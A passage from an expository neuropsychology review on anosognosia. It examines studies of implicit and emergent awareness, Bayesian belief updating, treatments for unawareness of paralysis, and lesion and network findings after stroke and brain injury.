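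The same paper reports an experiment on 21 people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, a milder decline that often precedes dementia. Twelve knew about their deficits and nine did not. In a brain scanner, the participants saw words in red, blue or green and pressed a button to indicate the colour, ignoring the meaning. The words were neutral (such as "apple"), negative (such as "war") or related to dementia (such as "forgetful"). As in Fotopoulou's experiment on paralysis, slower responses to words about the deficit would suggest implicit awareness.

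Patients took an average of 913 milliseconds to respond to dementia-related words, 900 for other negative words and 894 for neutral ones. These differences were not significant, and the equipment failed to record response times for five patients. The scans did show a difference between aware and unaware patients in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region that responds to emotional words. It responded about equally to dementia-related and other negative words in aware patients, but less to the dementia-related ones in unaware patients.

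This is weak support for implicit awareness, and one finding counts against it. Fotopoulou's unaware patients reacted more strongly than aware ones to sentences about their deficit, but the unaware patients in this study reacted less strongly. Their brain response was consistent with what they could report. Across all the patients with recorded times, a stronger response to dementia-related words was associated with more slowing (a correlation of 0.52). The region may therefore be involved in implicit awareness, but the correlation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

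In an earlier study by Martyr and colleagues, dementia-related words slowed unaware patients about as much as aware ones. But the same words also slowed the patients' caregivers, who did not have dementia. Such words may distract anyone whose life dementia has disrupted, so slower responses do not show that a patient knows about her own deficit.

In a larger study, *Implicit awareness in Alzheimer's Disease*, Ballotta, Maramotti and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to 40 patients and 37 healthy people, but response times varied so much that the researchers turned to a computer model. In simulations, the model produced the expected slowing when dementia-related words had high salience and other negative words had low salience. This shows that the model can represent implicit awareness, but whether unaware patients have it is still unsettled.

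### Errors that do not register

Some researchers think that people with Alzheimer's disease are unaware of their deficits mainly because they fail to register errors, rather than because they forget them. *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (Andrade, Guieysse and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 51 people who complained of poor memory but had normal test results. All had brain deposits of amyloid, a protein associated with the disease. Over five years, 15 developed Alzheimer's disease. The brain's electrical response to becoming aware of an error, measured during a memory test, grew weaker over time in those 15 people and stronger in the other 36. The 15 also became less aware of their difficulties.

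If emergent awareness is already declining when doctors diagnose the disease, purely mnemonic anosognosia may be less common than Agnew and Morris's followers have supposed. But a weaker signal may still be enough for patients to notice a failure, as it evidently was for Ansell's patients.

Andrade's account and the Cognitive Awareness Model differ on what happens to implicit awareness when error monitoring fails. Under the model, a patient whose comparator has failed should not adapt even unconsciously, because nothing reaches implicit memory. Andrade and colleagues think that a separate emotional system can preserve some implicit awareness. If that system were damaged instead, patients could name their deficits but would not care about them or change their behaviour. Researchers could test these accounts by checking whether patients who never notice their errors still become upset or more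 cautious after making them.

Supporters of the model also give emotion a role. Bertrand, Fischer and Mograbi (2020), in *Response*, suggest that people normally take an error seriously because it feels bad. Apathy, which is common in Alzheimer's disease, may remove that feeling, and more apathetic patients tend to be less aware of their deficits. If so, the bookkeeper could realise that she had missed her dentist appointment and still not take it into account when judging her memory.

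### Applying the model to brain injury

Amanzio, Bartoli and colleagues (2020), in *Executive Dysfunction and Reduced Self-Awareness in Patients With Neurological Disorders*, argue that the model also applies to frontotemporal dementia and acquired brain injury, because the symptoms overlap. Their evidence is very uneven. They found eight suitable studies of Alzheimer's disease, one of frontotemporal dementia (67 patients), and one of brain injury (a single stroke patient).

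The shortage is smaller than it appears from their search, because they looked for papers containing the phrase "reduced awareness", while researchers who study brain injury usually write "impaired self-awareness". Dromer and colleagues' systematic review of impaired self-awareness after traumatic brain injury included 95 studies. But few studies of brain injury test the model's distinctive claims. Similar symptoms are also weak evidence for applying the model to brain injury, since the model implies that "My memory is fine" can have three different causes.

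Most of the support for the model in brain injury comes from correlations between awareness and tests of executive function. Dromer's group found a significant link in 12 of 15 studies. Sigala and colleagues point out that the model can explain the other three, because a patient with a working comparator will still be unaware if the database does not update. The model is therefore compatible with both finding a link and not finding one. The tests also measure the comparator only indirectly, since a patient may be bad at switching between tasks but good at noticing her mistakes. In a trial with 98 people who had moderate or severe brain trauma, Cantor and colleagues improved executive function through training in planning and self-monitoring strategies, but self-awareness did not improve.

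Even the term "petrified self" does not identify which part has failed. According to Sigala and colleagues, Mograbi's group defines it as a failure to update and leaves open whether the cause is a faulty comparator or a failure to store the result in memory. Nobody has systematically separated the two after brain injury. Some people with brain injury judge their performance accurately and then return to their old beliefs. This looks like failed storage, but they may have remembered the evidence and rejected it. The electrician, for instance, could remember the missing shopping and still blame the noise in the shop.

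Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving patients a difficult memory test and asking them how they did, immediately and again a week later. A patient with a faulty comparator should be wrong both times, while one who cannot store the result should be right at first and wrong later. The researchers could also tell each patient how badly somebody else had done. A patient who forgets both her own result and the other person's has a general memory problem, while one who remembers only the other person's has trouble with information about herself. A patient who remembers both and still says her memory is excellent is drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence.

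The model explains little about that last patient. As Sigala and colleagues note, it does not specify in enough detail how comparison and updating work. It does not define how large a mismatch must be, or how many mismatches are needed, before a belief changes. That presumably depends on how much weight the person gives each failure and how sure she already was of her memory.

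## Awareness as the updating of beliefs about oneself

Bayesian accounts of the brain offer a rule for how much a failure should change a belief. In these accounts, a patient who is unaware of a deficit has not revised a belief that used to be true. The retired teacher could lift her left arm until three days ago, which explains where her belief that she can lift it came from, but not why she keeps that belief when she tries and the arm does not move.

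### The update in numbers

The rule depends on precision, the weight that a belief or an observation gets in proportion to its certainty:

new belief = (prior precision × prior + evidence precision × evidence) / (prior precision + evidence precision)

Suppose the teacher rates her left arm at 9 out of 10, tries to lift it and observes a 0. If her prior belief has a precision of 8 and the observation has a precision of 2, her new rating is:

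(8 × 9 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 7.2

If the precisions are the other way round, it is:

(2 × 9 + 8 × 0) / 10 = 1.8

The precisions are only illustrative, but they show how two people can see the same failure and draw very different conclusions. The same rule can also be written like this:

new belief = prior + learning rate × (evidence − prior)

learning rate = evidence precision / (prior precision + evidence precision)

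The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate is 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Precisions of 80 and 20 would also give a learning rate of 0.2, so we can't tell from a rating of 7.2 whether the teacher holds her old belief too firmly or gives too little weight to what she sees.

A low learning rate alone does not explain why anosognosia lasts. After the first failure, the teacher's new belief has a precision of 10, the sum of the precisions of her earlier belief and the new evidence. A second failure lowers her rating from 7.2 to 6.0, and ten failures lower it to 2.6. Someone who keeps trying to use a paralysed arm should therefore learn fairly quickly. If she still rates it highly after several weeks, either her failures have almost no weight or something keeps undoing what she learns.

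Alternatively, she may revise one belief but not another. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* describes a hierarchy with concrete beliefs at the bottom and abstract ones at the top. "My arm did not move just now" would be near the bottom, and "I can use my left arm" would be higher up. A failed movement could change the first belief without changing the second.

In other theories, the problem arises earlier. According to some, patients don't get good enough evidence of their paralysis, for example because of neglect. According to others, the brain fails to detect the mismatch between the movement it planned and what happened. A 2008 study by Fotopoulou's group supports the second view. Patients felt their paralysed arm move when they planned to move it themselves, but not when they expected someone else to move it.

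Langer and Bogousslavsky describe a theory in which delusions involve two factors, a deficit and an impaired ability to reject ideas that are implausible or conflict with the evidence. They ask what could cause the second factor, and a low learning rate is one possible answer. If a low learning rate affects beliefs in general, it should also show up in tasks unrelated to movement. Vocat's group found in 2013 that patients with anosognosia were overconfident and inflexible when gathering information in a verbal task.

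### Kirsch's experiment

In *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021) tested whether patients who notice a failure use it to revise their beliefs about what they can do. They studied 26 people with left-side paralysis after a right-hemisphere stroke, all within four months of the stroke. Eleven had anosognosia, and the other 15 knew they were paralysed.

Each patient attempted two everyday actions that need both hands, such as putting on gloves or buttoning a shirt. For one action, the object lay 30 cm to the left of the patient's midline, and for the other it lay 30 cm to the right. The patients made three judgements about each action, on a scale from 0 to 10:

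1. **Before trying**: how well they could do it in their current state.
2. **After trying for up to a minute**: how well they had done it.
3. **Immediately afterwards**: how well they could do it in their current state, now that they had tried.

They also rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 5. Since nobody could do any of the actions, the accurate answer was always 0.

Kirsch and colleagues expected patients with anosognosia to learn less from failures on the left, because neglect would draw their attention away from that side. They found this only for the third judgement. These patients overrated themselves on both sides before trying, but afterwards most recognised that they had failed, about equally well on both sides.

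When patients judged their ability again, their ratings differed by side (p = 0.04). On the right, only three of ten raised their ratings again, and most stayed close to what they had just observed. On the left, most of the 11 patients raised their ratings, and only three kept to what they had observed. One patient was sure of being able to put on gloves, saying "I just could not do it now" and that it would be no problem at home.

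This result counts against theories that place the whole problem at an earlier stage. A patient who says that he has failed must have registered some evidence of the failure. Some patients did not recognise their failures, however, so the experiment does not rule out an additional problem with monitoring movement.

Kirsch and colleagues treat the second judgement as emergent awareness and the third as anticipatory awareness. They conclude that emergent awareness influences anticipatory awareness less on the left than on the right. Strictly, the second judgement came just after the attempt, not during it, but this matters little here because a patient who has just spent a minute struggling with a glove probably based his answer on what he noticed during the attempt.

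They also describe the third judgement as being about other times and places, such as at home next week. But the question was about what patients could do "in your current state". The patient who mentioned home thought of another setting without being prompted, and other patients may not have done so.

The same patient seems to show emergent awareness without intellectual awareness, a profile that the pyramid excludes, because the patient acknowledged the failure in words and still claimed the ability. The patients studied by D'Imperio and colleagues are weaker candidates for this profile, since their ratings fell but they may not have admitted that they had failed.

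### What neglect and confidence explained

Kirsch and colleagues then tried to predict the third judgement from the first two. They could not measure precision directly, so they tried two substitutes.

One was the patient's own confidence. The learning rate was the confidence in the second judgement divided by the sum of the confidence in the first and second. The other was the patient's neglect score, from tests in which patients cross out lines and mark their midpoints. It ran from 0 for no bias to 100 for the greatest possible bias, and the learning rate was:

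1 / (1 + neglect score)

Suppose the teacher rates her ability at 9 before trying to put on the gloves and her performance at 1 afterwards, with a confidence of 4 both times. Her neglect score is 50.

prediction from confidence = 9 + (4 / 8) × (1 − 9) = 5.0

prediction from neglect = 9 + (1 / 51) × (1 − 9) = 8.8

If she then rates her ability at 8, the prediction from neglect is closer.

On the left, the predictions from neglect were significantly closer to the patients' actual ratings than the predictions from confidence (p = 0.008). The predictions from confidence were also significantly off on average (p = 0.04), while those from neglect were not. On the right, neither set of predictions was significantly off. The results there do not favour confidence over neglect, although Kirsch and colleagues had expected confidence to work best.

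In the neglect formula, a score of 1 on a scale from 0 to 100 already halves the learning rate and a score of 9 reduces it to a tenth, so the formula separates people with no neglect from everyone else and treats most of the rest alike. It also uses the same neglect score for both sides. Since patients' first two judgements did not differ between the sides, the formula predicts about the same third judgement on the left as on the right. It therefore cannot explain the difference between the sides, which is the study's main finding.

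The test of the predictions was also lenient. If a formula is 5 points too high for half the patients and 5 points too low for the rest, its average error is zero. *Updating Prospective Self-Efficacy Beliefs About Cardiac Interoception in Anorexia Nervosa*, which has a similar design, avoids this problem by calculating how far each person's actual learning rate is from the predicted one, regardless of direction.

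Kirsch and colleagues argue that confidence did worse on the left because patients cannot report precision, which in this theory is an estimate the brain makes without their knowledge. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers who can choose between several substitutes for precision after seeing the results will usually find one that fits.

Neglect cannot fully explain anosognosia, because each can occur without the other. Gainotti notes that patients with both still deny their weakness when they see the paralysed limb on their right. Patients in Kirsch's study also overrated themselves on both sides before they tried. That experiment was small, with one attempt per side, and needs repeating with more patients and attempts.

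### From the formula to the brain

In 2024, Mograbi and colleagues extended this approach to self-awareness in general. They start from predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to improve its predictions. *Self-awareness in Dementia* explains that the brain can reduce an error by changing the belief behind the prediction or by acting to change the input. The teacher could stop believing that her arm works, or stop trying to use it and so avoid most of the evidence that it doesn't.

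In the 2024 framework, as Sigala and colleagues describe it, self-awareness emerges from six processes. Three concern the body: sensing its internal state, feeling where its parts are and that it is one's own, and feeling that one causes one's own actions. The other three, which build on these, are metacognition, regulation of one's emotions, and memory of one's own life.

Unawareness can arise in three ways. In a top-down disruption, a mistaken belief distorts how the person interprets the evidence, as when the bookkeeper is so sure of her memory that she thinks the dentist's receptionist has made a mistake. In a bottom-up disruption, the evidence is faulty, as when the teacher no longer gets normal sensation from her arm. In the third, both disruptions happen and reinforce each other.

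This framework covers far more than the Cognitive Awareness Model, but it is less specific about brain mechanisms. Sigala and colleagues point out that it does not identify the prefrontal circuits involved or explain in any detail how the brain sets precision. Most of the evidence also comes from studies of one process at a time, whereas the framework describes how the six interact.

Sigala and colleagues try to fill part of this gap with Duncan's 2001 adaptive coding model, in which neurons in the prefrontal cortex have no fixed function and respond to whatever matters for the current task. Recordings from monkeys support this by showing that the same neuron can respond to one visual feature in one task and a different feature in another. If the task is to judge one's own performance, these neurons should represent information about oneself.

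In the combined account, predictive coding describes the calculation and adaptive coding describes how prefrontal neurons carry it out. Damage to the prefrontal cortex would then impair both executive function and self-awareness, because they depend on the same flexible neurons.

The account may also explain how patients could notice a failure without learning from it. Wójcik and colleagues recorded from monkeys' prefrontal cortex as the animals learned a new rule. The activity was broad and unstructured at first, then became selective for the features that mattered, and finally became abstract enough to apply to new stimuli. Sigala and colleagues compare this with learning about one's own deficit. A patient whose brain cannot complete the later stages might notice that he has failed to put on these gloves but never conclude more generally that he can't use his left hand.

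It is an appealing comparison, but a monkey learning a rule about pictures has no long-held belief to give up. Sigala and colleagues say clearly that nobody has directly tested their main claims in people with brain injury:

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Prefrontal neurons adapt to whatever the current task requires | Recordings from monkeys and brain scans of humans |
| Brain injury disrupts how these neurons represent information about oneself | Untested |
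| Failures have more weight when people have to judge themselves, when the result matters to them or when the mismatch is large | Untested after brain injury |
| Partial damage explains why executive function and awareness sometimes separate | Untested |
| Training executive function also improves awareness | Cantor's trial found no improvement in awareness |

The third claim goes beyond the formula, in which precision does not depend on the size of the mismatch. It is also hard to reconcile with anosognosia for hemiplegia. Kirsch's patients had to judge themselves, and many expected to do well at something they could not do at all, yet most of them soon returned to higher ratings on the left. Perhaps their brain damage prevented the usual increase in weight, but researchers would need to show that healthy people have this increase and that these patients do not.

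Sigala and colleagues suggest that executive training failed to improve awareness in Cantor's trial because patients can practise planning without practising judging themselves. They acknowledge that this explanation is untested too.

### Treatment as a test

If patients are unaware because their failures have too little weight in updating their beliefs, treatments that make failures clearer or more frequent should help. The formula also implies that the gains should last, because a belief that has moved from 9 to 2 should stay there until new evidence moves it.

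In 2015, Moro, Scandola and colleagues tried error-based training on four people who still had anosognosia for hemiplegia in the chronic phase after a stroke. The patients attempted actions they could not do, analysed their strategies and mistakes, and discussed why they had failed. All four were more aware of their paralysis after the training and at a later follow-up. The improvement was mainly in emergent awareness and only sometimes extended to more general awareness. The study had no control group, but spontaneous recovery is less likely at this stage than in the first weeks after a stroke.

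The *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) found only nine studies published since 2006, including this one. Five of the nine describe a single patient, and none was a randomised trial. One was the experiment on negative emotions mentioned earlier, and these are the other eight:

| Treatment | Patients | Effect on awareness |
|---|---|---|
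| Watching oneself on video (2009) | 1 | Immediate and permanent recovery |
| Watching oneself on video (2015) | 2 | Improved |
| Watching oneself on video (2024) | 1 | Improved dramatically, then relapsed |
| Error-based training (2015) | 4 | Improved |
| Stimulating the balance organs through the ear (2013) | 1 | Improved temporarily |
| Electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex (2014) | 1 | Improved temporarily, with eyes open |
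| Moving visual patterns, prism glasses or nerve stimulation (2012) | 5 | Temporary effects at most |
| Prism glasses (2018) | 1 | None, although neglect improved |

Kim and colleagues conclude that treatments aimed at self-monitoring work better and have longer-lasting effects than treatments designed for neglect. The table fits that conclusion, but it covers so few patients that one or two different outcomes could change the result.

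With the prisms, the patient's neglect improved but the anosognosia did not. This result does not rule out Kirsch's idea that neglect reduces the weight of failures, because the formula predicts a change in belief only when the patient has new evidence as well as higher precision. A fairer test would treat the neglect first and then have the patient attempt actions on the left.

The temporary improvements are harder to explain. If stimulation gives a patient's failures more weight, and she revises her belief as a result, the new belief should outlast the stimulation. Instead, her awareness fades when the effect wears off. Perhaps she only had better access to what her arm was doing at that moment and never revised the more general belief.

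The most dramatic recovery came from showing a patient a video of her own failed movements. This is a problem for another prediction by Sigala and colleagues, that feedback during a task changes beliefs more than delayed feedback does. A delay may help these patients because they see themselves from the outside and are no longer trying to move.

But video does not always work so well. When Besharati, Kopelman and colleagues (2015) used it with two patients, the benefits did not automatically extend to all areas of functioning. *another perspective on anosognosia* (2014), a blog post about that research, describes emotional support as an integral part of the treatment, so the video may not have produced all the benefits.

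The patient in the table who relapsed was DT, a man in his fifties whom Allum, Whittaker and Green describe in *Knowing and not knowing* (2024). Video sessions dramatically improved his awareness, but his anosognosia returned. Gainotti reports that DT found his new awareness extremely distressing and eventually tried to avoid further sessions. He takes the case as support for the view that patients deny deficits they cannot bear to face. The formula has no term for the distress a belief causes. Supporters of the updating account could say that distress lowers the weight of the evidence, but they would then have to explain why inducing negative emotions made other patients more aware.

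The best evidence on whether gains in self-awareness last comes from brain trauma. In *Do People With Severe Traumatic Brain Injury Benefit From Making Errors?*, Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 54 adults to eight 90-minute sessions of either error-based or errorless learning. In error-based learning, patients make mistakes and learn to correct them. In errorless learning, the therapist prevents mistakes as far as possible, so patients get little evidence against their beliefs. Error-based learning improved self-awareness more, as the formula would predict, but six months later the two groups no longer differed significantly. The error-based group may have lost some of its gains, or the other group may have caught up through mistakes in daily life.

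Gains in the moment can therefore become lasting self-knowledge, as they apparently did for the first video patient, but we have no good evidence that they usually do. One reason may be that patients attribute a failure to the place where it happened. If a man thinks he could put on his gloves at home, ten more failures in hospital may not change his mind. Sigala and colleagues recommend training in varied settings because, in theory, variety helps the prefrontal cortex form more general representations. Researchers could test this by having two groups fail the same number of times, one always in the same hospital room and the other partly at home, and asking both a month later what they can do.

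## Whether different kinds of awareness have different brain systems

If implicit and emergent awareness are separate abilities, damage to different parts of the brain should remove one and spare the other. Researchers have linked anosognosia to many brain regions, but this does not show that each kind of awareness has its own system. The regions could all belong to one system, or each could contribute to every kind of awareness.

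Good evidence for separate systems would be a double dissociation, in which some patients keep implicit awareness but lose emergent awareness and others do the reverse, along with a matching difference in where the two groups have brain damage. If some patients lost only emergent awareness but none lost only implicit awareness, emergent awareness might just be more fragile.

Researchers also have to compare the two kinds of awareness directly. Suppose damage to a region is significantly associated with poor emergent awareness (p = 0.04) but not with poor implicit awareness (p = 0.07). These results are nearly the same, so they give no reason to think the region matters more for one kind than for the other.

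### Twelve patients who denied their paralysis

Moro and colleagues came closest to this standard in their 2011 study of 12 patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia, who did two tasks between 22 and 177 days after their strokes.

The first task measured implicit awareness. The patients saw five large objects, including an umbrella and a tray of glasses, and said how many hands they would use to pick each one up and hold it level. All of them said two. They then picked up each object four times, and the researchers measured where the healthy hand took hold. A hand at the near end of the object scored 0%, and a hand in the middle scored 50%. An average of 25% or more counted as implicit awareness.

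The second task measured emergent awareness. The patients judged how well they could do five two-handed actions, such as clapping or dealing cards, before, during and after trying them. They scored 3 for an action if they realised they couldn't do it when they were told to, before trying, 2 if they realised while trying, 1 only after failing and 0 if they never did. The maximum was 15, and a total in the top quarter of the group counted as emergent awareness.

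| Patient | Hand position (%) | Recognising failure (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| FG | **40** | 4 |
| TD | **29** | 3 |
| DG | **28** | 3 |
| CF | **27** | 4 |
| CB | **25** | 4 |
| GH | 20 | 4 |
| MD | 18 | 7 |
| SA | 16 | 1 |
| SG | 10 | **8** |
| PS | 9 | 6 |
| NC | 0 | **9** |
| AG | 0 | **14** |

The scores in bold meet the cut-offs. Five patients had implicit awareness, three had emergent awareness, four had neither and nobody had both.

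These counts depend heavily on the cut-offs. Exactly three patients had emergent awareness because the cut-off selected a quarter of the 12, but every patient recognised at least one failure. AG realised before trying that she could not do four of the five actions, which is closer to anticipatory than to emergent awareness. On the other task, CB passed with an average of 25.2%. Neglect probably does not explain the low scores, since five patients who had neglect but knew about their paralysis held the objects at or near the middle.

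Moro and colleagues report a correlation of −0.68 between the two scores, which is more informative than the counts. Patients who did well on one task tended to do badly on the other, whereas the correlation should have been positive if both tasks measured a single quantity. But the result depends a lot on NC and AG. Without them, the correlation in the published scores weakens from about −0.7 to about −0.5, which is not significant with ten patients.

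One patient, PS, seemed to have explicit awareness without implicit awareness. He scored 1 in an interview rated from 0 (full awareness) to 23, but he took hold of the objects near one end, as if his other hand would help. He had also just said that he would use both hands, so his explicit awareness may have lapsed at the same time.

To find the lesions behind these differences, the researchers took the 11 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and, at each point in the brain, compared the scores of those with and without damage there. Poor implicit awareness was associated with damage to the middle of the temporal lobe and to white matter in front of the basal ganglia. Poor emergent awareness was associated with damage to the insula, the cortex next to it, the top of the temporal lobe and the white matter that connects these areas with the parietal lobe. Fotopoulou's study of implicit awareness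 also found more damage to the insula in patients who denied their paralysis than in those who acknowledged it.

The two results are not independent, so they are weaker evidence than they seem of the matching difference in lesions that the standard requires. Because the scores were negatively correlated, the patients who did worst on one task were mostly not the ones who did worst on the other. Any damage that the first group shared would therefore tend to be missing from the second, wherever it was. Even lesions unrelated to awareness would probably have produced two different maps. Moro and colleagues also warn that the analysis had little statistical power and that CT scans show white matter imprecisely.

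### A problem for the pyramid

The three patients with the best emergent awareness are a problem for the pyramid model, in which emergent awareness requires intellectual awareness. In the interview, each scored 17 out of 23 and got the worst possible score on the questions about their illness in general. They seemed to have no intellectual awareness, yet all three recognised that they could not clap or deal cards.

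A defender of the pyramid could reply that the patients gained both kinds of awareness at once. When NC notices that her left hand isn't helping with the cards, she learns that it doesn't work and can now say so. But then she knows about the deficit because she noticed the failure, whereas under the pyramid she must already know about the deficit to notice the failure.

The reply also fits some of these patients better than others. If NC had learned from her first failure that her arm was paralysed, she should have expected to fail at the next action. But before each of the five actions she said she could manage it, and she realised only during or after the attempt that she couldn't. AG, who foresaw four of her five failures, may well have learned from one of them.

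A defender of the pyramid could still say that NC knew her arm was bad after the first failure but did not see what this meant for the next action. She would then have intellectual and emergent awareness without anticipatory awareness, which the pyramid allows. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to ask her about the arm itself between actions.

The way the patients grasped objects counts against another possible defence, that they knew about their paralysis all along and the interview failed to bring it out. NC and AG took hold of every object by its very end, and SG did little better, so these three patients were among those with the least sign of hidden knowledge. A defender could also limit the pyramid to the patients it was made for, people in rehabilitation after a head injury. That would save the model, but it would no longer be a general account of how kinds of awareness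 depend on each other.

### Three systems for one syndrome

*Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, which Pacella and colleagues published in 2019, includes far more patients but uses a simpler measure of awareness. They compared 95 right-hemisphere stroke patients who had anosognosia for hemiplegia with 79 who knew that they were paralysed. They controlled for age, education, lesion size, time since the stroke, weakness, neglect and memory.

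The unaware patients more often had damage to the insula, the tip of the temporal lobe and the striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia. The researchers also estimated which tracts, the bundles of fibres that connect distant regions, each stroke had cut. Four tracts stood out, and Pacella and colleagues grouped them into three systems:

| System | Tracts | Suggested contribution to awareness |
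|---|---|---|
| Premotor loop | Frontal aslant and fronto-striatal tracts, which connect areas for planning movement | Monitoring movements and learning from failed ones |
| Limbic system | Cingulum, which connects areas for emotion and memory | General and anticipatory awareness, and understanding what others think about the paralysis |
| Ventral attentional network | Lowest branch of the superior longitudinal fasciculus, which connects the temporo-parietal junction with the lower frontal lobe | Treating signs of the paralysis as important |

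The best statistical model of who was unaware included all four tracts and all three damaged regions. The data were more than 150 times as probable under that model as under one with only the clinical and demographic information. Damage to any one system did not fully explain the unawareness, and Pacella and colleagues conclude that awareness of one's movements needs the three systems to work together.

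Each patient in the study had one score on Bisiach's scale, and the analysis used only whether it was 0 or at least 2. The study did not measure the levels of awareness, so the last column does not show that the premotor loop supports emergent awareness and the limbic system supports anticipatory awareness. The analysis can show that both systems matter for awareness of deficit, but not what each one does.

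If each level of awareness had its own brain system, a patient with damage only to the limbic system might deny her paralysis in an interview but notice when her arm failed to move. If the three systems support awareness jointly, damage to any one of them could weaken it at every level. The existing data are public and could provide a first test. The unaware patients' average score was 2.46, so roughly half of them must have scored 2, meaning they admitted the paralysis after a demonstration. Most of the others scored 3 and never admitted it. Comparing the two groups' lesions would show what damage prevents something like emergent awareness.

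Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, used a similar method on a very different sample. They searched for published cases that included a picture of the lesion and traced the lesions by hand onto a standard brain.

| | Pacella and colleagues | Monai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware patients | 95 | 28 |
| Comparison group | 79 patients who knew they were paralysed | 35 patients with mild to severe weakness |
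| Regions with more damage in unaware patients | Insula, temporal pole, striatum | None |
| Tracts in both studies | Lowest branch of the superior longitudinal fasciculus, frontal aslant tract | The same |
| Tracts in one study only | Cingulum, fronto-striatal tract | Arcuate, fronto-insular and frontal inferior longitudinal tracts |
| Allowed for neglect | Yes | No |

Both studies therefore implicate the attentional network and connections well beyond the motor system. Their results differ on whether damage to any particular region matters, but that may be because Monai and colleagues traced lesions from published pictures, which often show only one or two slices of the brain. The traced lesions averaged 27 cubic centimetres, compared with 74 in the comparison group. The result for the attentional network could partly reflect neglect, which 22 of the 28 unaware patients had, compared with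 12 of the other 35. Some of the published cases also came from research groups that supplied patients for the 2019 study, so the two samples may overlap.

In both studies, the researchers laid each lesion over scans of healthy people, ten in the first and 164 in the second, to work out which tracts ran through it. They didn't scan the patients' own tracts, so a disconnection map is another way of describing the lesion and can't show whether a tract still works in that patient.

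Lesions also tend to damage the same areas together, because strokes follow the blood supply. Suppose that damage to region A always causes unawareness and damage to its neighbour B never does. Of 100 patients, 40 have damage to A, and 32 of those also have damage to B. Of the other 60, only 6 have damage to B. Then:

unaware among patients with damage to B = 32 / 38 = 84%

unaware among patients without damage to B = 8 / 62 = 13%

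When two brain regions are often damaged together, one can appear to cause unawareness even if only the other does. Researchers with hundreds of patients can partly correct for this by looking at those with damage to only one of the two regions, but a sample of 11, as in Moro's lesion analysis, may include no such patients.

Recovery causes a different problem, because most people with anosognosia for hemiplegia regain awareness within weeks. Studies that test patients a month or two after the stroke therefore mostly include those whose anosognosia has lasted, and the lesions they find may explain why it lasted rather than why it began. Monai and colleagues describe a 2016 study of 70 patients in which the damage differed somewhat between early and persistent anosognosia. Early anosognosia was associated with damage to areas including the insula and basal ganglia, and persistent anosognosia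 with damage to frontal and temporal cortex and long tracts. A patient's awareness may also change from one week to the next while the lesion on the scan stays the same.

The Motor Unawareness Assessment would be a good starting point for a stronger study, because 17 of the patients adapted to their paralysis without acknowledging it and 15 did the reverse. These two groups already show a double dissociation, so the study could compare their lesions directly.

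### Self-awareness after brain trauma

Brain trauma often causes scattered damage, which makes lesion maps less useful. Ham's thesis, *Investigating the neural basis of self-awareness deficits following traumatic brain injury*, instead examines how brain regions work together. It includes a 2014 study of 63 people who still had symptoms at least two months after an injury.

The participants first did a task outside the scanner. An arrow pointed left or right, and they pressed the matching button. On a fifth of the trials, the arrow switched direction after a short delay, and they had to press the other button. The computer adjusted the delay so that everyone got about half of these trials wrong. Participants were supposed to correct any mistake at once, which required noticing it.

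Healthy people corrected 98% of their errors. Forty of the patients did about as well, but the other 23 corrected 69% on average. People usually slow down after an error. These 23 patients slowed down after errors they corrected but not after those they didn't, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the uncorrected ones. They were also slower and more variable in general, so Ham sees their poor monitoring as part of a wider problem with attention.

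The 23 patients also had poorer intellectual awareness. The two groups of patients described their everyday problems as about equally severe, but relatives of the 23 described more severe problems than relatives of the 40 did (p = 0.01). Because emergent and intellectual awareness were impaired in the same group, these results give no evidence that the two depend on different brain systems.

The clearest brain difference was in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that responds to many kinds of error. While the patients rested in the scanner, activity in this area was less strongly correlated with activity in the rest of a network of frontal and parietal regions in the 23 than in the 40. After errors on a simpler task, the 23 also had more activity in the left insula. The two groups did not differ significantly in lesion size or in damage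 to the tracts between the cingulate cortex and the insula, and lesion location showed no obvious pattern.

More brain activity does not necessarily mean better monitoring. *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging of Cognitive Control following Traumatic Brain Injury* reports that ten patients with severe trauma had more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex after errors than healthy people, although they made more errors. Ham suggests that the extra activity in the insula reflects inefficient processing. But the task in the scanner did not ask patients to report or correct their errors, so nobody knows which ones they noticed.

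These areas also cannot be essential for every kind of self-awareness. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) reports self-awareness that survived extensive damage to the insula, the anterior cingulate and the medial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. However, self-awareness is broader than knowing about a deficit.

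*Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury*, a systematic review by Terneusen and colleagues (2022), found only eight brain-imaging studies of awareness of cognitive and behavioural deficits, including Ham's. It sorts their measures into levels, and at first sight each level has its own brain areas:

| Measure | Level in the review | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
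| Self-ratings compared with a relative's ratings | Anticipatory | Damage and reduced activity in the right frontal lobe |
| Tasks in which people have to adjust their behaviour | Emergent | Weaker connections of the anterior cingulate cortex, more activity in the left insula |
| Confidence in each answer | Intellectual, or between intellectual and emergent | Connections between a network for thinking about oneself and one that responds to important events |

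But each level is measured differently, and filling in a questionnaire and correcting a wrong button press would probably involve different brain areas even if they reflected the same awareness. The labels are also open to dispute. A questionnaire about everyday abilities is a better measure of intellectual awareness, and confidence in an answer just given is a form of online awareness. Swapping the labels would link every level to a different set of brain areas, even though the results would be the same.

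The evidence for the right frontal lobe shows why direct comparisons matter. In a study by Schmitz and colleagues, patients with poorer self-awareness had less activity in an area at the top of the frontal lobe while they judged whether adjectives described them. The correlation was −0.26 on the right (p = 0.005) and −0.23 on the left (p = 0.16). Only the correlation on the right was significant, but the two are almost the same size, so they provide very little evidence about whether the right side matters more. Terneusen and colleagues acknowledge that the studies were too few and too varied to combine statistically, and that some did not correct for multiple comparisons.

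### Errors that people do not notice

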